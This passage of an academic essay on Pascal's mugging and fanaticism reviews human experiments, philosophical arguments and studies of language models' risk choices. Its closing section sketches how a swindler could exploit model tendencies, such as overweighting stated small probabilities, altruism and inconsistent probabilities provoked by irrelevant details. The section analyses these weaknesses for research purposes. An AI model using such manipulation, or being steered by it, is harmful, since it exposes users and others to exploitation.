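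By contrast, students valued a risky payment to themselves more when the alternative was a certain donation than when it was certain money for themselves. Exley argues that distrust of the Red Cross or the experimenter can't explain this, because the uncertain payment went to the student. In a separate task, students who used risk as an excuse were more likely to avoid finding out whether their choices were selfish. The results were similar when 44 other students could give money to another participant instead of a charity.

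When students could not keep the money, they treated risky donations much like risky payments to themselves. They valued unlikely donations at more than their expected value and likely ones at less, the same pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found for money. This is some evidence that people don't have a special dislike of long shots for charity, though the lowest probability was 5%.

In Pascal's mugging, the mugger asks for the victim's own money, so a victim who cites the tiny probability of success may partly be looking for a respectable reason to keep it. One could test this by giving the victim five dollars that they must either hand to the mugger or donate to an ordinary charity. If the risk was only an excuse, they should become more willing to choose the mugger.

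Excuses for keeping money can't explain why most of Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes's donors chose the sure-thing charity from a pair, because they had already decided to give and choosing the safer charity did not let them keep any more. Excuses might explain part of the difference when participants saw only one charity, since those who refused to donate kept all the money.

### A small chance of a large match

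Wealthy donors often promise to match what other people give. If the match is a lottery, fundraisers can offer a long shot without putting the donation itself at risk. *Jackpot for Good* (Ahles, Lahey and Palma, 2025) tested how people respond to such a match. In an online experiment, the researchers gave each of 1,402 Americans ten tokens worth 50 cents each, which participants could keep or donate to hunger charities. Each participant made a decision for each of three charities, and the researchers carried out one of the decisions at random, with real money.

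| Match for each token donated | Expected match in tokens | Average donation in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.46 |
| 1 token for certain | 1 | 5.16 |
| 10% chance of 10 tokens | 1 | 4.79 |
| 1% chance of 100 tokens | 1 | 5.11 |
| Half a token for certain | 0.5 | 4.54 |
| 1% chance of 50 tokens | 0.5 | 4.51 |
| 0.5% chance of 100 tokens | 0.5 | 4.99 |

Participants donated more when they had a 1% chance of triggering a 100-token match than when there was no match. The increase with a 0.5% chance of the same match was less clear, and the two lotteries with smaller prizes had no detectable effect. Ahles and colleagues conclude that a lottery with a large enough jackpot can raise about as much as a certain match, even if its expected value is half as high.

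The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers compared six kinds of match with no match, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. None of the differences in average donations would remain significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. This includes the increase from the certain one-token match, although earlier studies had found that such matches work.

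If the pattern is real, it resembles the way lottery players respond more to the jackpot than to the odds. Ahles and colleagues attribute it to people giving small probabilities too much weight. But if donors overweighted a 1% chance as much as Tversky and Kahneman's students did, they should have found the match with a 1% chance much more attractive than a certain one-token match, and they gave about the same in both cases. This objection isn't decisive, because a match might seem more attractive without making anyone give more. Previous research has generally found that people don't donate more when a match is larger than one to one.

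A donor who responds to a jackpot match may still refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. The charity keeps the donation even if it isn't matched, so the donor still does some good, whereas paying the mugger will almost certainly achieve nothing.

The 2024 EA Survey, which asks people involved in effective altruism about their views, included a choice without this safety net. One option was certain to avert 1,000 disability-adjusted life years, a unit that combines years lost to early death with years lived in poor health. The other had a 1.5% chance of averting 100,000, giving it an expected benefit of 1,500, or 50% more than the first.

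As with the mugger's offer, people who doubt the stated odds can refuse this gamble without rejecting expected value. They need only think the true chance of success is below 1%, perhaps because charities exaggerate their chances. Simply being unsure of the exact figure would not justify refusing. If the true chance is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5%, for example, the expected benefit is still 1,500.

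### How much lower the mugger's odds are

The probabilities in these studies are trillions of times larger than the 1 in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's dialogue.

| Study | Lowest stated probability | Unlikely outcome | Times larger than the mugger's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeo | 10% | The gamble saves everyone | 1 quadrillion |
| Exley | 5% | The charity or student receives the money | 500 trillion |
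| 2024 EA Survey | 1.5% | The intervention works | 150 trillion |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 1% | The explosion or the missile kills people | 100 trillion |
| Ahles and colleagues | 0.5% | The charity receives a bonus | 50 trillion |

Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes are not in the table because their probabilistic charities have no agreed chance of success. Yeo warns that his findings may not apply to much smaller probabilities, such as 0.001%, of very large outcomes.

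These results can't safely be extended to the mugger's odds. In Ryazanov and colleagues' Study 4, support fell by a little over 20 percentage points with each tenfold drop in probability. If that continued, nobody would support killing at a chance of 1 in 10,000. But the 40% who would kill at 1% may include people who follow expected value at any odds, in which case support would level off.

Study 4 would also be hard to repeat at much lower odds. To keep the expected number of lives saved at two, the scenario would need two million people in danger at one-in-a-million odds, and 20 quadrillion, about 2.5 million times the world's population, at 1-in-10-quadrillion odds. Participants might find so many people absurd and refuse to imagine them.

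Experiments could test probabilities much lower than 1% without this problem. Researchers could ask people to spend five dollars to remove a one-in-a-million chance that a disaster kills everyone in a city of a million, which would save one life in expectation. If the disaster threatened everyone alive, removing a chance of about 1 in 8 billion would have the same expected benefit. That is still more than a million times higher than the probability Bostrom's Pascal assigns to the mugger keeping his promise.

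## Whether the psychology discredits the refusal

People misjudge small probabilities so often that refusing to pay the mugger could be one more mistake. Wilkinson suspects that the most persuasive objection to fanaticism is that it just seems absurd, and he answers it with a debunking argument:

1. People misjudge small probabilities in cases where we know the right answer.
2. The feeling that fanaticism is absurd comes from the same insensitivity.
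3. That feeling is therefore weak evidence against fanaticism.

Wilkinson doesn't try to trace the feeling to a particular error, as the second premise would require. He argues that such errors are so widespread that we should give little weight to any intuition about what to do when probabilities are low, just as we might distrust a thermometer that is often wrong without knowing what is wrong with it today. This version of the argument is easier to defend, but if it works, it only removes a reason to reject fanaticism and doesn't provide a reason to accept it.

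### Mistakes with known answers

Some of the errors on Wilkinson's list are beyond dispute, such as the gambler's fallacy, in which people think a fair coin that has landed heads several times is due for tails. But that is a mistake about how likely something is, and the mugger's victim already has a figure for that. Mistakes about how to act on a known probability are more relevant.

The clearest error came from the people who considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Any sensible theory of choice implies that adding a risk of harm, and nothing else, makes an operation worse. The mock jurors' verdicts are less clearly mistaken, since other evidence could have justified them.

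Wilkinson calls it foolish to treat a 1% chance as zero, but a person can agree and still refuse the mugger. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024), a philosophical case against fanaticism, lists thresholds below which writers have proposed ignoring a probability. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, Condorcet 1 in 144,768 and Monton 1 in two quadrillion. Monton's threshold is 20 trillion times smaller than 1%, yet the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion still falls below it.

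Researchers can't check people's judgments against a known answer at the mugger's odds, because fanatics and their opponents disagree about what the right answer is. A fanatic can reply that people who misjudge a 1% chance are unlikely to do better when the odds are a hundred trillion times worse. That seems right, especially since people struggled to tell a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in 10 million.

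### Which way the errors push

People often overweight small probabilities that they read as numbers, which should make the mugger's offer look better than it is. Someone who refuses despite this bias may have better grounds than they realise. Similarly, if a thermometer that usually reads too high shows a temperature below freezing, it is probably freezing.

The fanatic can answer that nobody has measured whether people give too much or too little weight to probabilities this small, and that people may round them to zero.

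Errors about payoffs help the debunking argument more than errors about probabilities do. If 10²⁷ lives feel much like a million, the offer seems far less valuable than it is, which favours refusal. But some people who reject fanaticism believe that no payoff, however large, would be enough, and they can believe this without picturing a particular number. A fanatic may suspect that "however large" only makes these people think of something fairly large, and it is hard to see how an experiment could settle that.

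### Refusals that involve no mistake

A person who trusts larger promises less may be reasoning well, and the research on small probabilities gives no reason to think otherwise. Fanatics can rule out this reason for refusing by describing a long shot that doesn't depend on a promise.

Wilkinson describes a case without a swindler, which he calls Dyson's Wager after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000, which would certainly prevent one death if spent on bed nets against malaria. The donor could instead fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research might allow infinitely many happy lives to exist. The chance that the donation makes the difference could be as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition favours the bed nets, and distrust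 of a swindler can't be the reason.

The donor might still doubt that anyone could know such a figure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argues in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* that evidence is usually too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, which sometimes justifies rounding to zero. This differs from saying that small chances don't matter. But coarse evidence may fit 1 in 10⁵⁰ as well as zero, and a fanatic will ask why the donor should pick zero, the one value that makes the payoff irrelevant.

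Someone who believes that value has a ceiling has not misperceived anything either. A fanatic needs an ethical argument to show that this belief is wrong. Wilkinson offers one, arguing that a hundredth apple may be worth less to a person than the first, but an extra life is worth the same however many other people exist.

Barrett also rejects ceilings on value, although he opposes fanaticism. He compares saving 1,000 lives for certain with a 90% chance of creating a future with 10²⁷ lives. The second option seems much better, but if the world is already close enough to the ceiling, saving 1,000 lives could add nearly all the value the ceiling still allows, and the first option would be better.

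How serious this is depends on how quickly value approaches the ceiling. If the value of N people is BN/(B + N), with the ceiling B set at one million, and the world already contains 8 billion people, the 90% chance of a vast future is still worth about 7 million times as much as saving 1,000 lives. A ceiling that value approaches gradually can therefore avoid Barrett's result, though the value of saving someone still depends on how many other people there are.

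### Does the refusal survive reflection?

Barrett accepts that first reactions to tiny probabilities may be unreliable, but argues that the conviction against fanaticism grows stronger the more we reflect on it.

Given modest further assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any finite good. Fanatics trying to do good should then spend their time looking for slight differences in the probability of infinite value. Barrett finds this absurd. Wilkinson accepts that a tiny probability of infinite moral gain is better than a modest certain gain. If the debunking argument casts doubt on our reaction to the mugger, it also casts doubt on Barrett's, because both are reactions to a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

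The other reason concerns the St Petersburg game. Under the same assumptions, a fanatic must consider some gambles better than every outcome they could produce. Suppose a fanatic who values money in proportion to its amount holds a ticket for a game that pays $2, $4, $8 and so on. They will pay a small fee to swap it for one for a second game, played with a separate coin, that pays a dollar more at every stage. The second coin is then tossed, and the new ticket turns out to be worth, say, $9. The fanatic values the unplayed first game above any finite sum, so they will pay any amount to swap back. They end up with their original ticket and have lost both payments.

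People don't need a feel for very small numbers to find this strange, so the debunking argument hardly applies. A fanatic can object that the trouble arises only in games with infinitely many possible outcomes, which nobody can offer. Barrett acknowledges that people who ignore small probabilities can also fall into losing sequences of trades, but he considers the fanatic's position worse because there is no limit to how much the fanatic will give up.

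Barrett argues from theory and reports no data on whether reflection makes people more certain. The two nearest studies are only indirect evidence, and neither tested a single long shot with a tiny, known probability. In Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes's study, numeracy did not predict which kind of charity people chose, and the lesson on expected value gave no clear result. In the other, experts and novices bid for the St Petersburg game by a similar rule.

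A direct test would be to ask people whether they would accept a long shot, have some of them work through the size of the numbers and the arguments on both sides, and ask everyone again a week later. The exercise should make people more willing to accept if they refuse because they lose track of how large or small the numbers are, and firmer in their refusal if Barrett is right.

### The continuum argument

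Wilkinson also gives positive reasons to accept fanaticism. One, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better. Multiplying that chance by 0.999999 and raising the number of lives to a 1 followed by 10 billion zeros seems better still. Each further step cuts the probability by the same tiny proportion and increases the payoff enormously. After about 37 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10 quadrillion. If every step is an improvement, this last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

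Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes similar trades for years of happy life. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Someone who stops after ten trades has a better than 99% chance of ten billion years. Someone who makes 50,000 trades has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and will almost certainly die soon afterwards.

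The argument relies on two principles. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Minimal Trade-Offs, as Wilkinson calls it, means that a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for some slight proportional loss of probability. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas present the resulting choice as a trilemma in which we must accept recklessness (roughly fanaticism), accept timidity (refusing such a trade at some point), or give up transitivity. Wilkinson concedes that some readers will find it easier to reject Minimal Trade-Offs than to accept fanaticism.

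The intuitions behind the steps are open to much the same doubt as the refusal. Someone who readily gives up a one-in-a-million share of their chance of success may be rounding that loss to zero, as people did with the 1% risk from the operation. Making this mistake once does little harm, but the argument depends on people accepting the loss 37 million times. In about seven-eighths of the steps, both probabilities are also below 1%, where Wilkinson himself thinks intuitions deserve little weight.

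A fanatic could answer that we learn the principle from ordinary choices and extend it by theory. Nearly everyone would prefer a 99% chance of saving ten people to saving one person for certain, and it is hard to say why the principle behind that preference should fail at lower odds. But people who reject fanaticism already deny that rules which work in ordinary choices must hold at the extremes, so they have no special reason to trust this one there.

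Barrett compares the continuum argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, a slight reduction never seems to make a probability negligible, even though 90% clearly matters and, in his view, some probabilities clearly don't. If the boundary is vague, every step can look like an improvement while the conclusion is still false. Vagueness also explains why a threshold of exactly 1 in 144,768 sounds ridiculous.

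The reply is good, but it implies that at some point in the series, even if nobody can say where, no increase in the payoff makes up for a tiny loss of probability. Wilkinson considers it absurd for a gamble's value to depend so heavily on such a small difference.

### The price of ignoring small probabilities

Barrett points out that people who want to ignore small probabilities can't ignore every unlikely outcome. Any outcome is unlikely when described in enough detail, so they would end up ignoring everything. Under a better rule, called tail discounting, they ignore outcomes so good that the chance of doing at least that well falls below a threshold. They ignore extremely bad outcomes in the same way, then take the expected value of what remains.

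Even this rule can make a choice depend on lives it doesn't affect. Barrett gives an example that uses 20% in place of a tiny probability to keep the numbers simple. A long shot has a 20% chance of saving 1,000 lives, while a safe option saves one for certain. An uncertain number of people also live elsewhere, and the choice can't affect them. The example has five equally likely cases.

| Number of lives | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
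|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives elsewhere | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the long shot | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In order of size, the totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000 with the long shot, and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the safe option. The long shot offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given total, and a better chance of reaching a very high one. This makes it the better option under stochastic dominance, a principle that most theories of choice accept. So a person who would refuse the long shot on its own has to accept it here.

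In Wilkinson's version, the people elsewhere belonged to the ancient Indus Valley civilisation, and their lives have no connection with the gamble. With the right kind of uncertainty about how well those lives went, stochastic dominance again favours the long shot. But a person who rejects fanaticism would go back to refusing the long shot as soon as archaeologists found out how well those lives went, whatever the answer. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to make a choice now that you would reverse no matter what you learned.

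Barrett leans towards judging each option only by the difference it makes, so that the Indus Valley no longer affects the decision. This sometimes violates stochastic dominance, a drawback he accepts. He also notes that when gambles have infinitely many possible outcomes, even fanatics face a conflict between stochastic dominance and the principle that unaffected lives should not matter. The dispute is unresolved, but it threatens the refusal more than the debunking argument does, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intuitive grasp of small numbers.

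Ignoring small probabilities also doesn't deal with small *changes* in probability, as in Tarsney's example of voting. Someone who finds it absurd to give up a great deal for a tiny chance of success will probably find it just as absurd to do so for a tiny reduction in a substantial risk of human extinction.

But Tarsney argues that anyone who refuses every such trade will have circular preferences. Suppose a person always prefers saving one extra life for certain to removing a one-in-a-million chance of any loss, however large. A drum contains a million numbered balls, and one drawn at random will determine how many lives are saved. Every ball is initially worth one million lives. The person can add one life to every ball in exchange for taking a million lives off ball number 1. They accept, because there is only a one-in-a-million chance that ball number 1 will be drawn. They then accept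 the same trade for ball number 2, and so on through the drum. After a million trades, every ball has gained a million lives and lost a million, so the person is back where they started, even though they considered every trade an improvement.

To avoid circular preferences, they must turn down at least one of the trades, and so let a one-in-a-million chance outweigh a certain gain. Tarsney's proof assumes only that preferences should not be circular, that people should prefer a better certain outcome to a worse one, and that every outcome has a possible better one and a possible worse one.

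Tarsney recommends a middle position that does not require people to accept long shots and allows them to have no settled preference between some long shots and some certain gains. He defends a similar view about extreme risks in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026). On that view, rationality permits a range of attitudes and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If he is right, two people can respond differently to the same long shot without either making a mistake, even if psychology explains the difference.

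### Refusal as a rule of thumb

Some defences of ignoring small probabilities appeal to human limits. Wilkinson discusses one from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who argues that people have limited time and can't calculate exact probabilities for every outcome, so any reasonable rule must allow a margin of error. On his view, a chance within that margin of zero may count as zero. Wilkinson replies that the margin would need its own margin, and so on until people could ignore everything. This reply has the same form as the puzzle of the heap, and Barrett's answer to the continuum argument seems to work against it too.

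Monton argues that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and each person lives once. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life. For moral choices, he answers that many people take gambles, and if enough of them follow expected value, some long shots will succeed. The mugger's odds are too low for that to help much. If all 8 billion people alive each accepted one independent offer at 1 in 10 quadrillion, the chance that any would succeed is less than one in a million. The offers may not be independent. If they all depend on whether magic exists, and it doesn't, they will all fail.

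A simpler defence is that people meet far more swindlers than real long shots. Someone who refuses every stranger promising a fortune for a small payment will avoid many losses and save the effort of working out the odds.

Whether this habit is worth having depends on the size of the promises as well as the number of swindlers. Even if only one offer in 1,000 is genuine, someone who goes by expected value should accept them all if the genuine ones repay more than 1,000 times the price. For it to be right to refuse promises of every size, the share of genuine offers would have to fall at least as fast as the promised return rises, just as confidence in a single mugger's promise would.

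Records of unsolicited offers could show whether the psychology discredits the refusal. Researchers would sort the offers by the return they promised and find out how many people received it. If strangers honoured 1 in 20 promises of a tenfold return, a dollar would bring back 50 cents on average. If they honoured 1 in 1,000 promises of a hundredfold return, it would bring back only 10 cents, and the habit of refusing would be even more useful against the larger promise. The records would have to include offers that people turned down, because someone who always refuses never learns which strangers were honest. Researchers should also check whether people who pay once receive more such offers afterwards, since that would be another disadvantage of paying.

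Such records could support refusing strangers, but they would have little bearing on Dyson's Wager. The debunking argument is most convincing against a donor who rejects the positronium research because it sounds like a swindle. That donor is relying on a habit formed by experience with swindlers, and that experience is no guide to the value of an honest long shot.

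## Whether language models show the same tendencies

Language models are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, and developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A model has never lost money to a swindler, so if it refuses the mugger, the refusal must come from its training. A model trained on human writing may refuse as people do, although Yudkowsky worried that an artificial intelligence might pay the mugger.

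### What training could teach a model

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. People who write about strangers promising fortunes probably advise against paying, so a model could learn to refuse without calculating anything. But people also write lottery advertisements and vivid warnings about unlikely disasters, which could teach the opposite habits. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, proposes that human attitudes to risk are embedded in language, so models acquire these biases when they learn the language.

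Developers then train models on human ratings. If raters prefer answers that refuse the mugger, this training will make refusal more likely. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) suggests that such training might give models strong preferences even where common-sense morality has no obvious answer. *Humanline* (2025) applies prospect theory to the training itself, replacing the true probabilities of the model's outputs with the probabilities people would perceive. Since these are not the odds of a gamble, the method need not change how a model treats such odds.

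Training text also includes defences of expected value, from textbooks to Wilkinson's case for fanaticism. Developers can ask for the calculation directly, as in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), where prompts tell a model to work out the expected value of each choice and pick the higher one. In one example, paying 50 for certain is better than taking a 20% chance of losing 300, because the gamble's expected loss is 60. A model that applied this rule to the mugger's offer would pay if the promised reward were large enough.

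These influences pull in different directions. Knowing that a model learned from people is therefore not enough to predict its answer.

### Gambles with stated odds

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same choices between gambles. They correlated each model's choices with the participants' choices and with those of an imaginary agent that always maximises expected payoff. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of choices rose and fell together perfectly.

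The reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the imaginary agent. The models that Ge and colleagues class as conversational, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people depart from expected value. None of the seven models chose much like people, though Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices.

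Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain most of the difference. The conversational version of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell into the second group, while its mathematical version chose much more like the payoff-maximising agent. But more capable models are not always more consistent. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how context changes choices that depend on price and quality, and found that the largest Gemma model was about three times as sensitive to context as the smallest.

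It is less clear whether models overweight small probabilities. Ge and colleagues fitted a weighting curve in which a value of 1 means no distortion and lower values mean that small probabilities count for more than they should. The estimate was 0.79 for people and between 0.80 and 0.89 for six of the seven models. The formula fits the choices of two reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think, almost perfectly, but the estimates are 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 1.16 for Olmo, which imply opposite distortions. The experiment used only three basic pairs of gambles, so quite different curves can predict the same choices. With a second version of the formula, the estimate for people fell from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as precise.

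Risk aversion is easier to detect. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that when a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value, most models took the gamble on only 11% to 38% of trials, although gpt-4o-mini did so on 57%. The standard estimate is that people weigh a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain, but the estimates for these models were between 0.88 and 1.59. The prospect of losing five dollars to the mugger should therefore deter a model less than it deters a person.

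### Numbers of lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people, and looked for values of the outcomes that would explain the choices. The formula a ln(N) + b, where a and b are constants, often fitted the value of saving N lives very well. On this curve, going from 10 lives to 1,000 adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 100,000.

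The flattening that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models resembles the one psychologists have found in people, but their method could have produced it. They inferred values from how reliably a model chose one outcome over another. Suppose a model chooses 1,000 lives over 10 as reliably as it chooses 100,000 over 1,000. The method will then give the same value to the increase from 10 to 1,000 as to the increase from 1,000 to 100,000, even if the choices are equally reliable only because the comparisons are equally easy.

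*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) lists similar scores. For the model Qwen3.5 9B, saving one cockroach scored −2.16, saving two humans 2.27 and saving 60 humans 2.91. Saving 30 times as many people added 0.64, about a seventh of the gap between the cockroach and the two humans. The study found that preferences like these often fail to motivate a model's behaviour, so the scores may not reliably predict what the model would do to save 60 people.

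A model's response to numbers can also depend on whether it receives them as text or in an image. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. When Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4o-mini read the dilemmas as text, they favoured the sacrifice more strongly as the number saved rose. When they saw the same dilemmas as images, the number had almost no effect. The change of format affected Gemini much less. A test that used only images would have made the first two models look insensitive to scope.

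Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility. Across 23 models, the more capable ones came closer to doing so. A model would be a fanatic if it valued gambles this way at any odds and its utility grew with the logarithm of the number of lives, without an upper limit.

We can't yet conclude that capable models are fanatics. Mazeika and colleagues give a 50% chance of $100 as an example of a gamble, and a model could value that correctly while still rounding tiny probabilities to zero. Testing longer odds would not reveal this if the prizes stayed small. A one-in-a-million chance of $100 has an expected value of a hundredth of a cent, so a model that treats the chance as zero makes almost no error. A test would need to pair tiny probabilities with enormous payoffs to show whether a model is fanatical.

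### Moral biases stronger than people's

Some human biases are stronger in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to realistic dilemmas with people's. According to an earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study used 22 dilemmas, a representative sample of 285 Americans, and the models GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers sometimes asked a model for advice and sometimes asked it to answer as a participant would.

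The models showed a stronger omission bias than people, more often favouring doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 people, found the same pattern. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. People had no such tendency. But in dilemmas that set self-interest against the good of others, Cheung and colleagues found models more altruistic than people.

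The mugger asks his victim to act, so omission bias favours refusal. The habit of answering "no" also favours refusal if he asks, "Will you give me the wallet?", but it would favour paying if he asks, "Will you keep the wallet?" Altruism could favour paying under either wording when other people's lives are at stake.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive even to relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. This criticism applies to any experiment that presents each dilemma in only one form. Cheung and colleagues at least varied the question, which is how they discovered the bias towards "no".

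In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), negative wording affected answers to financial dilemmas nearly twice as much as answers to medical ones. If this holds generally, relying on a single phrasing is particularly unwise when the question involves a request for money. However, the comparison used only two scenarios of each kind.

### Human-looking answers to the St Petersburg game

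A model can give a human-looking answer without reaching it the way people do. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to bid for the St Petersburg game. They ran each model at two settings of temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. At the lower temperature, 25 models named a finite sum, with a median of $20. At the higher one, 26 did, with a median of $10.

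Huang and colleagues say these bids resemble people's, since both are far below the game's infinite expected value. But the models bid several times as much as people do. Hayden and Platt's results imply that a typical person would bid about $3 for this version, in which the smallest prize was $2.

The difference became obvious when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses. The expected value was now $21, and most models bid exactly that. Nobody should offer more for the shortened game than for the full one, because it never pays more and occasionally pays less. Yet at the higher temperature, half of the finite bids for the full game were $10 or less, while 26 of the 28 models bid in line with the shortened game's expected value. At least 11 models must therefore have offered more for the shortened game.

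A plausible explanation is that these models use the expected value when it is a usable number and otherwise give the kind of modest sum people mention when discussing the paradox. Ignorance of the expected value doesn't explain the modest bids, because 23 of the 28 models still named a finite sum for the full game when Huang and colleagues told them to calculate it first.

Stating how much money the player had also changed the models' offers. When the prompt gave a sum of $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models offered all or nearly all of it, or an unlimited amount. People bid little for the game, and mentioning their savings presumably wouldn't change that.

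Huang and colleagues did not ask people their questions, and one of their standards for a human-like response is doubtful. It requires a lower bid for the shortened game, so a model that perfectly copied Hayden and Platt's participants, who bid about the same whatever the maximum prize, would fail it. But bidding exactly $21 is no closer to what those participants did.

Models may also be inaccurate at predicting how people choose. Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that models predict more rational choices than people actually make. Later results from Huang and colleagues suggest that asking models to answer as a human helps only a little. They classified each model's responses to four variations of the game, which gave 112 patterns. Adding the words "Imagine you are a human" at the lower temperature raised the number they considered human-like from 13 to 27, but 73 patterns stayed in the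 same non-human category. Training models to follow instructions had a similarly limited effect. In comparisons between three pairs of Qwen models, it lowered 25 of 48 bids but moved only 10 of 42 patterns closer to what the researchers considered human-like.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B, on Psych-101, a dataset of results from psychology experiments. Centaur predicts many participants' decisions well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues against treating this success as a sign of human-like thinking and recommends examining the training data carefully. If the gambles in that data stop at chances of around 1%, as they do in much of the research on people, Centaur has no examples of human choices at odds as long as the mugger's. Even if two models match people equally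 well at 1%, their predictions could differ completely at 1 in 10 quadrillion.

### Separating a copied answer from a shared process

A model might refuse Bostrom's mugger because its training text includes discussions in which people refuse him. Researchers could test this with an unfamiliar story that uses the same numbers. For example, a laboratory might ask for $5 to repeat an experiment that has a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of leading to a cure worth 1,000 quadrillion happy days. If a model refuses the mugger but agrees to pay the laboratory, it may have learned its refusal from discussions of the mugger.

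It may also just trust laboratories more than muggers, so the researchers need to change the speaker separately from the wording. They could have a trustworthy person make the original offer and a swindler make the new one. They would also vary the probability and the payoff one at a time, and sometimes ask whether to *keep* the money instead of whether to pay. Different reasons for refusing predict different results:

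| Why the model refuses | Same odds and trust, unfamiliar story | Much better odds, familiar story | Trusted speaker, familiar story | Asked whether to keep the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a familiar answer | May pay | Still refuses | Still refuses | Keeps it |
| Ignores chances below a threshold | Still refuses | Pays if the chance is high enough | Still refuses at the same odds | Keeps it |
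| Distrusts the speaker | Still refuses | Little change | More willing to pay | Keeps it |
| Tends to answer "no" | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses | Gives it up |

Raising the payoff while keeping the odds fixed would also distinguish models that ignore tiny chances from models that follow expected value with no limit on how much a payoff can count. The first kind should keep refusing to pay, while the second should eventually agree.

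*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) presents the same choice to a model in three ways, as a probability threshold, as a statement of how much worse one mistake is than another, and as a bet. For example, the choice to pay $5 for a chance of $10 million could be worded as an instruction to pay if the chance exceeds 1 in 2 million, a warning that wrongly refusing is about 2 million times as bad as wrongly paying, or a bet at odds of about 2 million to 1. An expected value maximiser would respond the same way to all three. Payne used a related method, giving five models decisions embedded in stories and then the same core decision as pure mathematics.

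People should answer the same questions in the same formats, since human choices also depend on wording. Researchers should repeat each question, swap the order of the options, and ask the model for the probability that the promise will be kept. If the model's answers change in the same way as people's across these variations, it is much less likely to be repeating a memorised response. Its internal process could still be quite different from theirs, but the resemblance would be more useful for predicting its behaviour in new cases.

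### Which human habits would protect a model

Suspicion of generous strangers would probably protect a model best, because a larger promise could make it less willing to pay. Insensitivity to large numbers would protect it less, since a large enough promise would still succeed unless the model limited how much any outcome could be worth. Rounding tiny probabilities to zero would also protect it, but might lead it to ignore real but unlikely disasters. A model may not draw the line between impossible and unlikely where a person would. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that models' word predictions do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones, although predicting words is a different task from deciding which possibilities to ignore.

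Other human habits would make a model easier to exploit. If it overweighted small stated probabilities, the mugger could succeed with a smaller promise, and if it neglected probability, he could rely on a vivid threat. The altruism that Cheung and colleagues observed would also help him, provided he threatened other people and not the model's own interests.

The trick of asking for a probability before naming the payoff could also work on a model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for probabilities of events based on stock returns, then calculated the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the answers. Consistent probabilities would have allowed no such profit, but the models' answers often did, and irrelevant details could increase the inconsistency tenfold. A mugger who adds such details to his story might obtain a probability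 that conflicts with the model's other estimates, then build his offer around it.

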